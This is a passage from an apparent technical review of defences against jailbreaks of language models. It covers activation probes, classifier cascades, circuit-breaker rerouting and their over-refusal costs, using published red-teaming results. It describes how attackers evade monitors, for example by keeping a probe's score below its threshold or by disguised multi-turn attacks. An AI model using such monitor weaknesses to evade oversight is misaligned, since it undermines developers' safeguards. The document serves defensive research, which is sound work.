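The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that total, so most of the remaining compute went to screening harmless conversations. A probe can do this screening with almost no extra compute, because it reads activations that the protected model has already produced.

### How the probe works

The probe is linear. At each token it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score,

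$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, joined into one long vector. A positive score means that the probe considers the exchange more likely harmful than not. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, or some 21,000 times as many.

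Training is complicated because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token as it appears. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout that paragraph.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm:

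$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 20, the average is −2.5, and the probe still classifies the text as harmless. In use, the probe computes a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

They also weighted the loss at each position by how strongly the probe suspected harm there:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

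Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and BCE is the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The temperature $\tau$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate.

Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The third position gets 99.8 percent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.69 if all three positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.04 instead of 1.03, because the one false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This matches how the system works in use, where a single alarm can stop the answer.

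Both changes lowered the attack success rate on recorded jailbreaks, and combining them lowered it more than either did alone. The probe worked best when it used every layer, which brought the rate down to about 1.4 percent.

In the final system, the probe watches all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange, and the decision depends on

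$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

With scores of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the combined score is 0.65. If the classifier were more confident that the exchange was harmless and gave −3, the combined score would be −0.25. Once an exchange reaches this stage, an attacker has to keep the weighted sum low, and fooling only the probe or only the classifier may not be enough.

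The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. On the same scale as before, compute fell from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The design's obvious weakness is that an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the threshold never reaches the classifier. But the threshold is low, and the system escalated about 110 exchanges for every one it refused.

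### Four systems under human attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version of their defence. They gave the attackers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's on a list of expected details. The table shows the results, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the counts.

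| System | Model guarded | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
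| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The intervals treat discoveries as rare, independent events. For the last system, which had one vulnerability, the upper limit is the expected count $\mu$ at which one or none would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$e^{-\mu}(1 + \mu) = 0.025, \qquad \mu \approx 5.57.$$

Dividing 5.57 by 198,000 queries gives 28.1 per million.

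All four intervals include every rate between 10.0 and 20.5 per million. This overlap doesn't prove that the systems are equally robust, but a direct comparison of the first and last is also inconclusive. If those two had the same true rate, chance would produce a split of 13 to 1, or one more favourable to the last system, about 15 percent of the time. The evidence that adding the probe improved robustness is weaker still. At the rate observed for the cascade without a probe, red teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none almost half the time.

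The intervals understate the real uncertainty because one attacker may send thousands of queries while developing a single idea, so the queries are not independent attempts. The last two systems also guarded different models and faced a revised bounty programme, with a top reward of $35,000, higher payments for universal attacks and scoring guides for the attackers. These incentives and guides probably helped the attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. But four of the eight questions were new, and they could have been easier or harder than the old ones.

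Red teamers in the programme found four attacks that got all eight questions answered on the first system and one, which took 100 hours to develop, on the exchange classifier. They found none against either cascade, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues report no such outside jailbreaks for the cascade with a probe, which attackers in the programme worked on for an estimated 1,736 hours.

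The savings in computation are much better established. The final system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 percent overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The change in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87 percent drop, from the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported to 0.05 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which makes the drop just under a third. The refusal rate rose compared with the cascade that had no probe.

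### What reading the activations adds

A probe doesn't change the model's weights, so a badly calibrated one can block harmless answers but can't make the answers it lets through any worse. The developer can also adjust the probe's threshold without retraining.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether reading activations gives information that the text alone doesn't, using about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming. They set every detector to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations, then compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one.

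The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so we would expect them to make similar mistakes. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave a lower ASR than combining the two text classifiers, even though the probe adds almost no computation. This is good evidence that the activations added information that a second text classifier didn't.

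The reason is less clear. The probe reads the internals of a model larger than either text classifier, and it uses a simple weighted sum, while each classifier uses a whole language model. Either difference could make the probe's errors less similar to theirs. A fairer control would be a text classifier as large as Sonnet 4, or a probe on another model reading the same conversation. Cunningham and colleagues also used the test data to choose the weight for each pair of detectors, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, though equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

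Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its output. The experiment with recorded exchanges can't support this, since the attackers had not been trying to fool that probe. The red-teaming of the final system is more relevant, but its result of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries doesn't show how much the probe contributed and how much the classifier did. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The overall refusal rate mostly doesn't reflect this problem because few conversations are about science.

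### Probes and rerouting at the same rate of over-refusal

The 2024 circuit breakers experiments give the most direct comparison of reading activations with changing them. Zou and colleagues trained both linear and small neural network probes on the same harmful and harmless text they had used for rerouting. Each probe read one layer, the 16th in Mistral and the last in Llama-3, and stopped the answer if it flagged any token. The table gives the results with over-refusal matched on WildChat.

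| | Mistral-7B: neural probe | Mistral-7B: rerouting | Llama-3-8B: neural probe | Llama-3-8B: rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on harmless requests | 3.6% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| ASR, plain request | 12.5% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| ASR, jailbreaks written by people | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ASR, TAP-T | 26.2% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| ASR, GCG | 14.6% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| ASR, optimised input embeddings | 13.0% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
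| Average ASR | 14.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Without any added defence, attacks in the same five conditions succeeded 80.6 percent of the time on average against Mistral and 32.6 percent against Llama-3. The neural probe therefore achieved about 96 percent of rerouting's reduction on Mistral and 87 percent on Llama-3. The linear probe did somewhat worse, with average attack success rates of 19.0 and 9.0 percent. The neural probe thus offers developers most of rerouting's benefit without retraining. Rerouting still looks better on Llama-3 for developers concerned about the remaining successful attacks, since the neural probe let through more than twice as many.

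The test was easier on the probes than on rerouting. Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers didn't know about the probes. GCG and the embedding attack search for inputs that make the model produce harmful text, which requires getting past the defence if the model is rerouted. If a probe guards an unchanged model, the search can succeed without evading the probe, which may then catch the answer. An attacker with the weights could search for inputs that both produce harmful text and evade the probe, but there is no figure for how often that would have worked here.

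These were simple probes, however. They used a single layer and had neither the smoothing nor the weighted loss that Cunningham and colleagues later found useful. A 2026 probe might match or even beat rerouting against the same attacks. But better training wouldn't necessarily help against attacks that change the activations. The classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained had the same hidden-layer sizes as the 2024 probe, and it too made errors on long conversations. Retraining a probe on long conversations would be much easier than retraining a whole model, but the probe would still need the right examples.

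### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows where such probes fail at a second developer, Google DeepMind. The work informed the probes now deployed in Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in the study read only the user's input, not the model's answer. Cybersecurity is difficult for any detector because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

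The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the same input.

| Errors | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
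| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 10 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the attack. Taking the highest score instead would find the attack, but one mistaken high score on a harmless token would cause a false alarm, and long prompts contain many harmless tokens. One probe of this kind raised false alarms on 44 percent of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe takes a weighted average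 over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages, which largely avoids both problems.

Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations from prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' fast memory. Running a probe still takes very little compute.

The selected probe missed fewer existing jailbreaks than Flash did but twice as many newly disguised attacks and multi-turn attacks. Rerouting and LAT showed the same pattern, since their results against familiar automated attacks overstated how well they would resist people. The probe's result also counts against Anthropic's suggestion that internal representations are especially hard to manipulate, at least in this domain.

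Kramár and colleagues call the set of newly disguised attacks "adaptive red teaming", but the attacker didn't adapt to the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once, and a separate check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The researchers first tried a version in which the attacker got feedback and revised its prompts, but it did not do significantly better. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

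Like Cunningham and colleagues, they got the best results from a cascade. When the probe sent Flash the 8 percent of cases it was least certain about, the combined error was lower than for either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. A probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Their measure of error weights ordinary false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, since almost all real traffic is harmless. A probe can therefore score well overall and still miss a large share of one kind of attack.

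### What developers deploy

Other 2026 releases follow a similar design. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. Anthropic reports in the system card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the model's cybersecurity classifiers effectively detect cyber use, though this is the company's own assessment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems also have two stages, but the first stage classifies a conversation's topic, such as biology, rather than detecting jailbreak attempts.

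False alarms from these safeguards fall mainly on people who work in the guarded fields, so the average refusal rate can understate the burden on those users. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5. Part of the difference probably comes from a policy change rather than more accurate detection, since NeuralTrust notes that Opus 5 now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

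In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) observe that no major developer is publicly known to have adopted adversarial training, LAT or circuit breakers. They suggest over-refusal and complicated implementation as possible reasons. Some developers may use these methods without disclosing it. Still, public information suggests that developers prefer monitors, and the monitors that use a model's internals work by reading them.

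Nasr and colleagues broke small stand-alone detectors, and McKenzie and colleagues showed that attackers can also break pipelines with several layers, so the wide use of these defenses does not prove that they are robust.

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues tested a rerouted or LAT-trained model, and Cunningham and colleagues mention both methods only as related work. The closest substitute is still the comparison by Zou and colleagues, which used simple probes, small models and attackers who ignored the probes. Results from separate studies can't be compared directly, because the rerouting experiments measured success rates on hundreds of HarmBench requests about many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's measured how often people broke a system guarding one narrow domain. A direct test would protect one copy of a model with rerouting and another with a probe and classifier,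 match their refusal rates, and pay the same people to attack both.

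## What integration costs and when the gain repays it

Zou and colleagues used rerouting to train each of their text models for 20 minutes on one A100 processor, which would cost a dollar if rented at $3 an hour. Most of the burden of integrating it comes from choosing the settings, retesting the model after every change, and the model's refusals of harmless requests.

### The parts of the cost

| Cost | Adversarial data training | Rerouting or LAT | Activation probe | Text classifier |
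|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access during training | Fine-tuning, even through a hosted service | Weights, activations and gradients | Activations | Text only |
| Main choices | Mix of examples | Layers, loss weights or perturbation size, training length | Layers, loss, threshold | Examples, threshold |
| New version of the protected model | Train again | Train again, perhaps with new settings | Train the probe again | Keep the classifier and retest |
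| Extra compute per query | Usually none | None | Almost none | A second model on some or all traffic |
| Covering a new kind of harm | Retrain and retest the model | Retrain the adapters and retest the model | Retrain the probe | Retrain the classifier |
| Making the defence stricter or looser | Retrain | Retrain | Move the threshold | Move the threshold |

Layers that work for one model may not suit another. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 in their text models but only at layer 16 in their image model, where the adapters covered layers 14 to 16. They also used different loss coefficients for Llama-3 and Mistral. A developer who tried three sets of layers, three coefficients and three training lengths would need 27 runs. On an 8-billion-parameter model, those runs would take nine hours of computing, and the developer would also have to test each of the 27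 resulting models for robustness, over-refusal and capability. Human testing of a single model could take 120 hours, with one attempt at each of Scale AI's 240 requests and a 30-minute limit per attempt.

Poor settings can also leave a model useful but almost unprotected, so a developer who checks only its usefulness would miss the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, rerouted three models and attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak and a set of harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B stayed useful after rerouting, but its average attack success rate fell only from 18.1 to 16.9 percent. Lu and colleagues got large reductions by rerouting a Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size, so the settings or the training data are more likely the cause than the model.

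Probes also depend on the model they read. Cunningham and colleagues studied a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the one they deployed reads Claude Sonnet 4.5. Retraining a probe is fairly easy, since using more than about a quarter of their data brought no improvement. A developer can use a text classifier on the next model without retraining it, but still has to check that it works on that model's style of answer.

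Later reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for rerouting. Zou and colleagues rerouted chat models that were already finished. If a developer continued with reinforcement learning afterwards, the rewards would depend on the model's answers, and nothing would keep the rerouted activations from changing. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon removed the effect of circuit breakers. Reinforcement learning may do less damage to it, but the safest plan is to reroute last and repeat the process after each new round of training, although this could damage skills the model has just learned. A developer could instead add the rerouting loss to the reinforcement learning, which would mean collecting activations from a frozen reference model throughout.

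Rerouting has a clear advantage once the model is in use, because it adds no computation to a query. But users see incoherent text when the circuit breaker fires. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects this and replaces the output with a message that the request is considered harmful. The probe needs little computation, but the developer then has to maintain a monitor, which rerouting alone does not require.

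Rerouting also preserves coding and math ability better than some training on text. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn refusals lowered Mistral's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 34.8 to 27.4 percent, while rerouting lowered it to 33.5 percent. On Llama-3, fine-tuning lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school math, from 79.1 to 76.2 percent, while rerouting lowered it to 78.5 percent.

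### How often rerouted models refuse harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 WildChat requests. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama-3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, researchers at Confirm Labs reported a larger increase for Llama-3, from 4 to 38.5 percent, on prompts from OR-Bench's 80,000-prompt set.

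Both results can be right, because most WildChat requests have nothing to do with forbidden subjects, while OR-Bench's harmless prompts sound suspicious. If rerouting raised refusals by 34.5 points on suspicious-sounding prompts and had no effect on others, a 4-point rise on WildChat would mean that about 12 percent of its requests resembled OR-Bench's. The WildChat figure is the better estimate of how often an average user will be refused, and the OR-Bench figure is more relevant to a nurse, a lawyer or a security engineer.

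WildChat also resembles the ordinary conversations in the retain set used in rerouting. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* suggested this as a reason for the gap and noticed that models rank differently on the two tests. Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 percent of WildChat requests in Zou and colleagues' test, over three times as many as the rerouted Llama-3, but it refused far fewer on OR-Bench. The WildChat rate must therefore include refusals that have little to do with suspicious wording.

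The Confirm Labs researcher who answered these comments thought rerouting had made the model react to words instead of the whole request. The model refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law", and to respond to a remark that a neighbour was a drug dealer. The commenter who asked about the gap replied that the model could not be relying on keywords alone, because it also rejected a euphemistic request to kill someone and harmful requests translated into French.

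Some of the difference between studies comes from scoring. Zou and colleagues looked for refusal phrases and, for rerouted models, also for text so improbable that it was probably gibberish. The scoring program released with a sample of *OR-Bench* answers looks only for refusal phrases. It would not count a refusal if a model broke off into gibberish on a harmless prompt, so phrase matching can understate the over-refusal of a rerouted model.

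Refusal rates also depend on which part of OR-Bench a study uses. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) plotted the activations that OR-Bench prompts produce in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Prompts from the 80,000-prompt set, which models rarely refuse, lay close to ordinary harmless prompts, while those from the hard subset of 1,000 lay closer to harmful ones. This explains why the same unmodified Llama-3 refuses 4 percent of prompts in the Confirm Labs test and 65.2 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test, which used the hard subset.

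The increases in refusals look more consistent as a share of the prompts that Llama-3 answered before rerouting. In the Confirm Labs test, the rerouted model answered 36 percent fewer prompts than the original. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, which added multi-turn training data, refusals on OR-Bench rose from 8 to 36 percent, so the model answered 30 percent fewer prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset rose from 65.2 to 74.2 percent, so the model answered 26 percent fewer. The results of these two experiments differ much more on PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Refusals rose from 13.7 to 52.0 percent in Lu and colleagues' experiment and from 11.3 to 14.7 percent in Zhang and colleagues'. The harmful examples used for rerouting can therefore matter as much as the choice of test.

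Defences that don't use a model's internals can also cause this kind of over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, including two that only add text to the prompt. Both kept refusals below 1 percent on science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who measures over-refusal only on ordinary tasks will miss this increase with any of the defences.

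Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the same models. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate (ASR), then the average over-refusal rate on PHTest, FalseReject and the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Model | Original | Preference training on text | Rerouting | X-Boundary | Overlap weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% / 13.5% | 16.9% / 59.7% | 9.3% / 37.5% | 11.0% / 27.4% | 12.2% / 21.0% |
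| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% / 40.3% | 5.2% / 55.9% | 7.5% / 45.2% | 11.3% / 41.8% | 8.6% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% / 15.1% | 6.3% / 56.8% | 16.9% / 15.6% | 17.1% / 15.0% | 17.1% / 14.8% |

On Mistral, rerouting stopped more attacks than preference training and refused fewer harmless requests. On Llama-3, preference training stopped more attacks but also refused more harmless requests, so neither method was clearly better. On Qwen, rerouting and both of its variants barely changed the model.

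The last column is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which modifies rerouting. They had trained simple classifiers to separate the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones, and found that these classifiers put suspicious-sounding harmless prompts on the harmful side. Pushing away everything in that region moves the harmless prompts too. Their method therefore gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble these prompts. With $r_i$ for the activations of harmful example $i$, and $h$ for the average activations of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, the weight is

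$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\cos(r_i,\,h)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(r_j,\,h)/T}}.$$

If $T = 0.5$ and two examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 17 percent of the weight and the second gets 83 percent. The method also puts the start of a harmful answer before each refusal in the retain set, to give the model more context when it refuses.

On Llama-3, this version refused fewer harmless requests than the original model and still let through fewer attacks. Part of the improvement may come from training on prompts from a benchmark that was also used for one of the tests. On FalseReject, which is a fairer check, refusals fell from 44.4 to 24.8 percent, while on PHTest they rose by one point. Rerouting therefore does not have to cause severe over-refusal, but avoiding it requires another dataset and another setting to tune.

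### The protection a defence adds

A developer who already has other defences should judge rerouting by the attacks it would stop that the best available data training and classifiers would not. Suppose a classifier misses 2 percent of attacks, and a rerouted model without a classifier lets through 10 percent. An attack has to beat both, so the share that succeeds is

$$P(\text{beats both}) = P(\text{beats classifier}) \times P(\text{beats model} \mid \text{beats classifier}).$$

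Suppose 2 percent of attacks get past the classifier and 10 percent beat the rerouted model when it is tested alone. Out of 10,000 attacks, 200 get past the classifier. If the two defenses fail independently, rerouting stops 180 of those 200, and $0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.2$ percent of all attacks succeed. If every attack that beats the classifier also beats the model, rerouting stops none of them, and 2 percent succeed, the same as if the model never refused. Papers on rerouting usually report the 10 percent figure, which is the same in both cases.

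This calculation still overstates the gain from rerouting, because the model it replaces would already have refused some of the 200 attacks. If good adversarial-data training already stops 100 of them and rerouting would stop 180, the gain is 80 attacks.

The developer has to weigh that gain against the costs. Let $N$ be the number of attacks over the model's lifetime, $m$ the share that the classifier misses, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the shares of those that succeed before and after rerouting. Rerouting pays for itself if

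$$N m (q_0 - q_1) H > R h + F,$$

where $H$ is the average harm from a successful attack, $R$ the number of additional harmless requests refused, $h$ the cost of each such refusal and $F$ the cost of training, tuning and testing.

Refusals of harmless requests can easily outweigh everything else on the right-hand side. A service with a million conversations a day, of which one in 10,000 is an attack, would face 100 attacks a day. The classifier would miss two, and rerouting would stop at most 1.8 of those on average, assuming that the two defenses fail independently and that the model would otherwise comply. If rerouting raised harmless refusals by 4 percentage points, as it did for Llama-3 on WildChat, it would also turn away about 40,000 harmless conversations a day, or at least about 22,000 for each attack stopped. With an increase of only 0.1 points, it would turn away at least about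 560 per attack stopped.

A developer might accept either ratio to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent an insulting poem. But anyone willing to accept 40,000 more refusals a day could also make the classifier stricter, which takes no retraining. Rerouting is therefore worthwhile only if it stops more attacks than a stricter classifier would at the same refusal rate. The Confirm Labs researcher similarly said of the original results that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to have it refuse more.

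### How much the failures overlap

In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how circuit breakers combine with an outside defence that is not a classifier. Many automated multi-turn attacks use a second language model to score each answer and guide the next message. D-Judge rewords the protected model's answers so that their meaning stays the same but the scores become misleading. The attack then continues with unpromising approaches or stops too early.

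The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3-8B. The last column multiplies the shares of successful attacks that remain under each defence, which gives the combined effect the two would have if they worked independently.

| Attack | No defence | Circuit breakers | D-Judge | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Chain of Attack | 59.5% | 23.4% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
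| ActorBreaker | 23.9% | 14.9% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 32.9% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| X-Teaming | 50.6% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Average | 45.6% | 17.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

Circuit breakers lowered the average ASR by 28.6 points on an undefended model but by only 7.7 points on one that D-Judge already protected. However, they stopped 72 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the protected model, slightly more than the 63 percent they stopped on the undefended one. The two defences therefore failed on largely different attacks. X-Teaming is the exception, because it got past both defences more often than it would have if they failed independently. But many of the rates are consistent with a test of about 159 requests, which would make the excess only three or four conversations.

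A classifier would probably overlap with rerouting more than D-Judge does. D-Judge interferes with the attacker's scoring and would do little against a human attacker who reads the answers. A harm classifier and a rerouted model both respond to harmful content, so an attack that disguises the content well could beat both. An attacker who can test messages against the complete system will also search for those attacks, which pushes the result from 0.2 percent towards 2 percent.

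Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that defences using activations can catch attacks that text classifiers miss, but a developer can get that benefit from the probe without retraining the model. Rerouting would be worth the retraining only if it stopped attacks that get past both the probe and the classifier. Long conversations that make harmful answers look harmless in the activations could defeat both rerouting and the probe.

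### Three deployments

A company that hosts a frontier model already has classifiers and probes for its most dangerous subjects, so rerouting can help there only against the few attacks that get past them. Cunningham and colleagues think the whole system's robustness depends mainly on how robust its classifiers are. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, ordinary harmlessness training stopped far fewer of the red teamers' prompts than the classifiers did. That could mean that training the model helps little against prompts designed to get past classifiers, or that the training could be much improved.

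The company can test this with fairly little effort by rerouting a copy of the model and replaying the attacks that have beaten its classifiers. If the copy also complies with most of them, the company has no reason to continue. If the copy stops most of them, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attackers had not adapted to the rerouted copy. Until a company has an encouraging result, the refusals that rerouting would cause across millions of users are a good reason not to do it.

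The calculation changes for subjects that the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic's published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while HarmBench also includes fraud and harassment. Where there is no classifier, $m$ is 100 percent, so every additional attack that rerouting stops compared with data training counts toward its gain. But each successful attack on these subjects usually does less harm, and harmless requests about them are more common.

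Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, so any protection has to be inside the model. Rerouting could help developers who build products on the model and give users only a chat window. It does little against someone who fine-tunes the weights, and even harmless fine-tuning by a customer may remove it. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that larger Llama-3 models had more dangerous capabilities once safeguards were gone. Rerouting is therefore worth adding to an open release to reduce casual misuse, if over-refusal stays low, but it can't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it. Filtering the pretraining data is a better use of effort against people who have the weights, at least for specialised knowledge.

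A small developer without staff to build classifiers may gain the most from training on internals. Its existing protection is likely to be weak, it avoids the cost of running a second model on every query, and one person can do the training if the developer has the weights. A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has no access to activations and can train only on data. The main danger for a small team is that training will fail unnoticed, as it did on Qwen. The team should compare the rerouted model with a version trained on refusals, using several kinds of attack and a set of suspicious-sounding harmless prompts that neither version trained on. If it can't run those tests, an existing open classifier with an adjustable threshold is a safer choice, because a setup mistake doesn't alter the model.

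### Why no major developer is known to use it

McKenzie and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no major developer was publicly known to have adopted circuit breakers or LAT. Gray Swan AI, where Zou did the original work, built circuit breakers into Cygnet, but Cygnet is a version of a model with only 8 billion parameters. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could train a model to resist attempts to disguise harmful content, but they don't mention rerouting the Claude models that their classifiers guard.

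Cost is one explanation. Large developers release new versions often, and they would have to tune and test each one after reinforcement learning. Over-refusal also affects paying customers directly. But Anthropic accepted nearly 24 percent more computation for an early version of its classifiers, and a short adapter run needs much less. If cost is the obstacle, it therefore comes from refusals and staff time rather than computation. Later methods such as X-Boundary and overlap weighting reduce the refusals, but they date from 2025, and their results come from models of at most 14 billion parameters.

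Developers may also find the evidence too weak. Researchers have broken circuit breakers with embedding attacks, reinforcement learning and human red teaming, and one commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* cited a report that Cygnet had been broken within three hours of work. Defenders of the method can answer that a breakable defence may still be useful. Another commenter argued that making an attacker run GCG four times as often for each success would be a very strong result, and companies still use classifiers that attackers have broken. But Anthropic and Google have published tests of monitors on their own large models, and there is no comparable public evidence for rerouting.

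The third explanation is secrecy, since companies disclose little about how they train their models and describing a defence could help attackers. Users can often tell when a classifier has blocked an answer, but rerouting combined with a polite refusal would look like ordinary safety training, so a developer could be using it without outsiders knowing. But Anthropic and Google have described their probes in detail, including the loss functions, so the secrecy would have to apply to training and not to monitoring. That is possible, because a company can replace a probe more easily than a model once attackers have learned how the defence works.

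Weak evidence and over-refusal together seem the most likely explanation. They would lead a company that already has working monitors to put off rerouting even if it thought the method promising, and they don't require guessing what companies are hiding. The absence of announcements is still poor evidence that rerouting fails on large models, because companies would have little reason to publish bad results and might prefer to keep good ones private.
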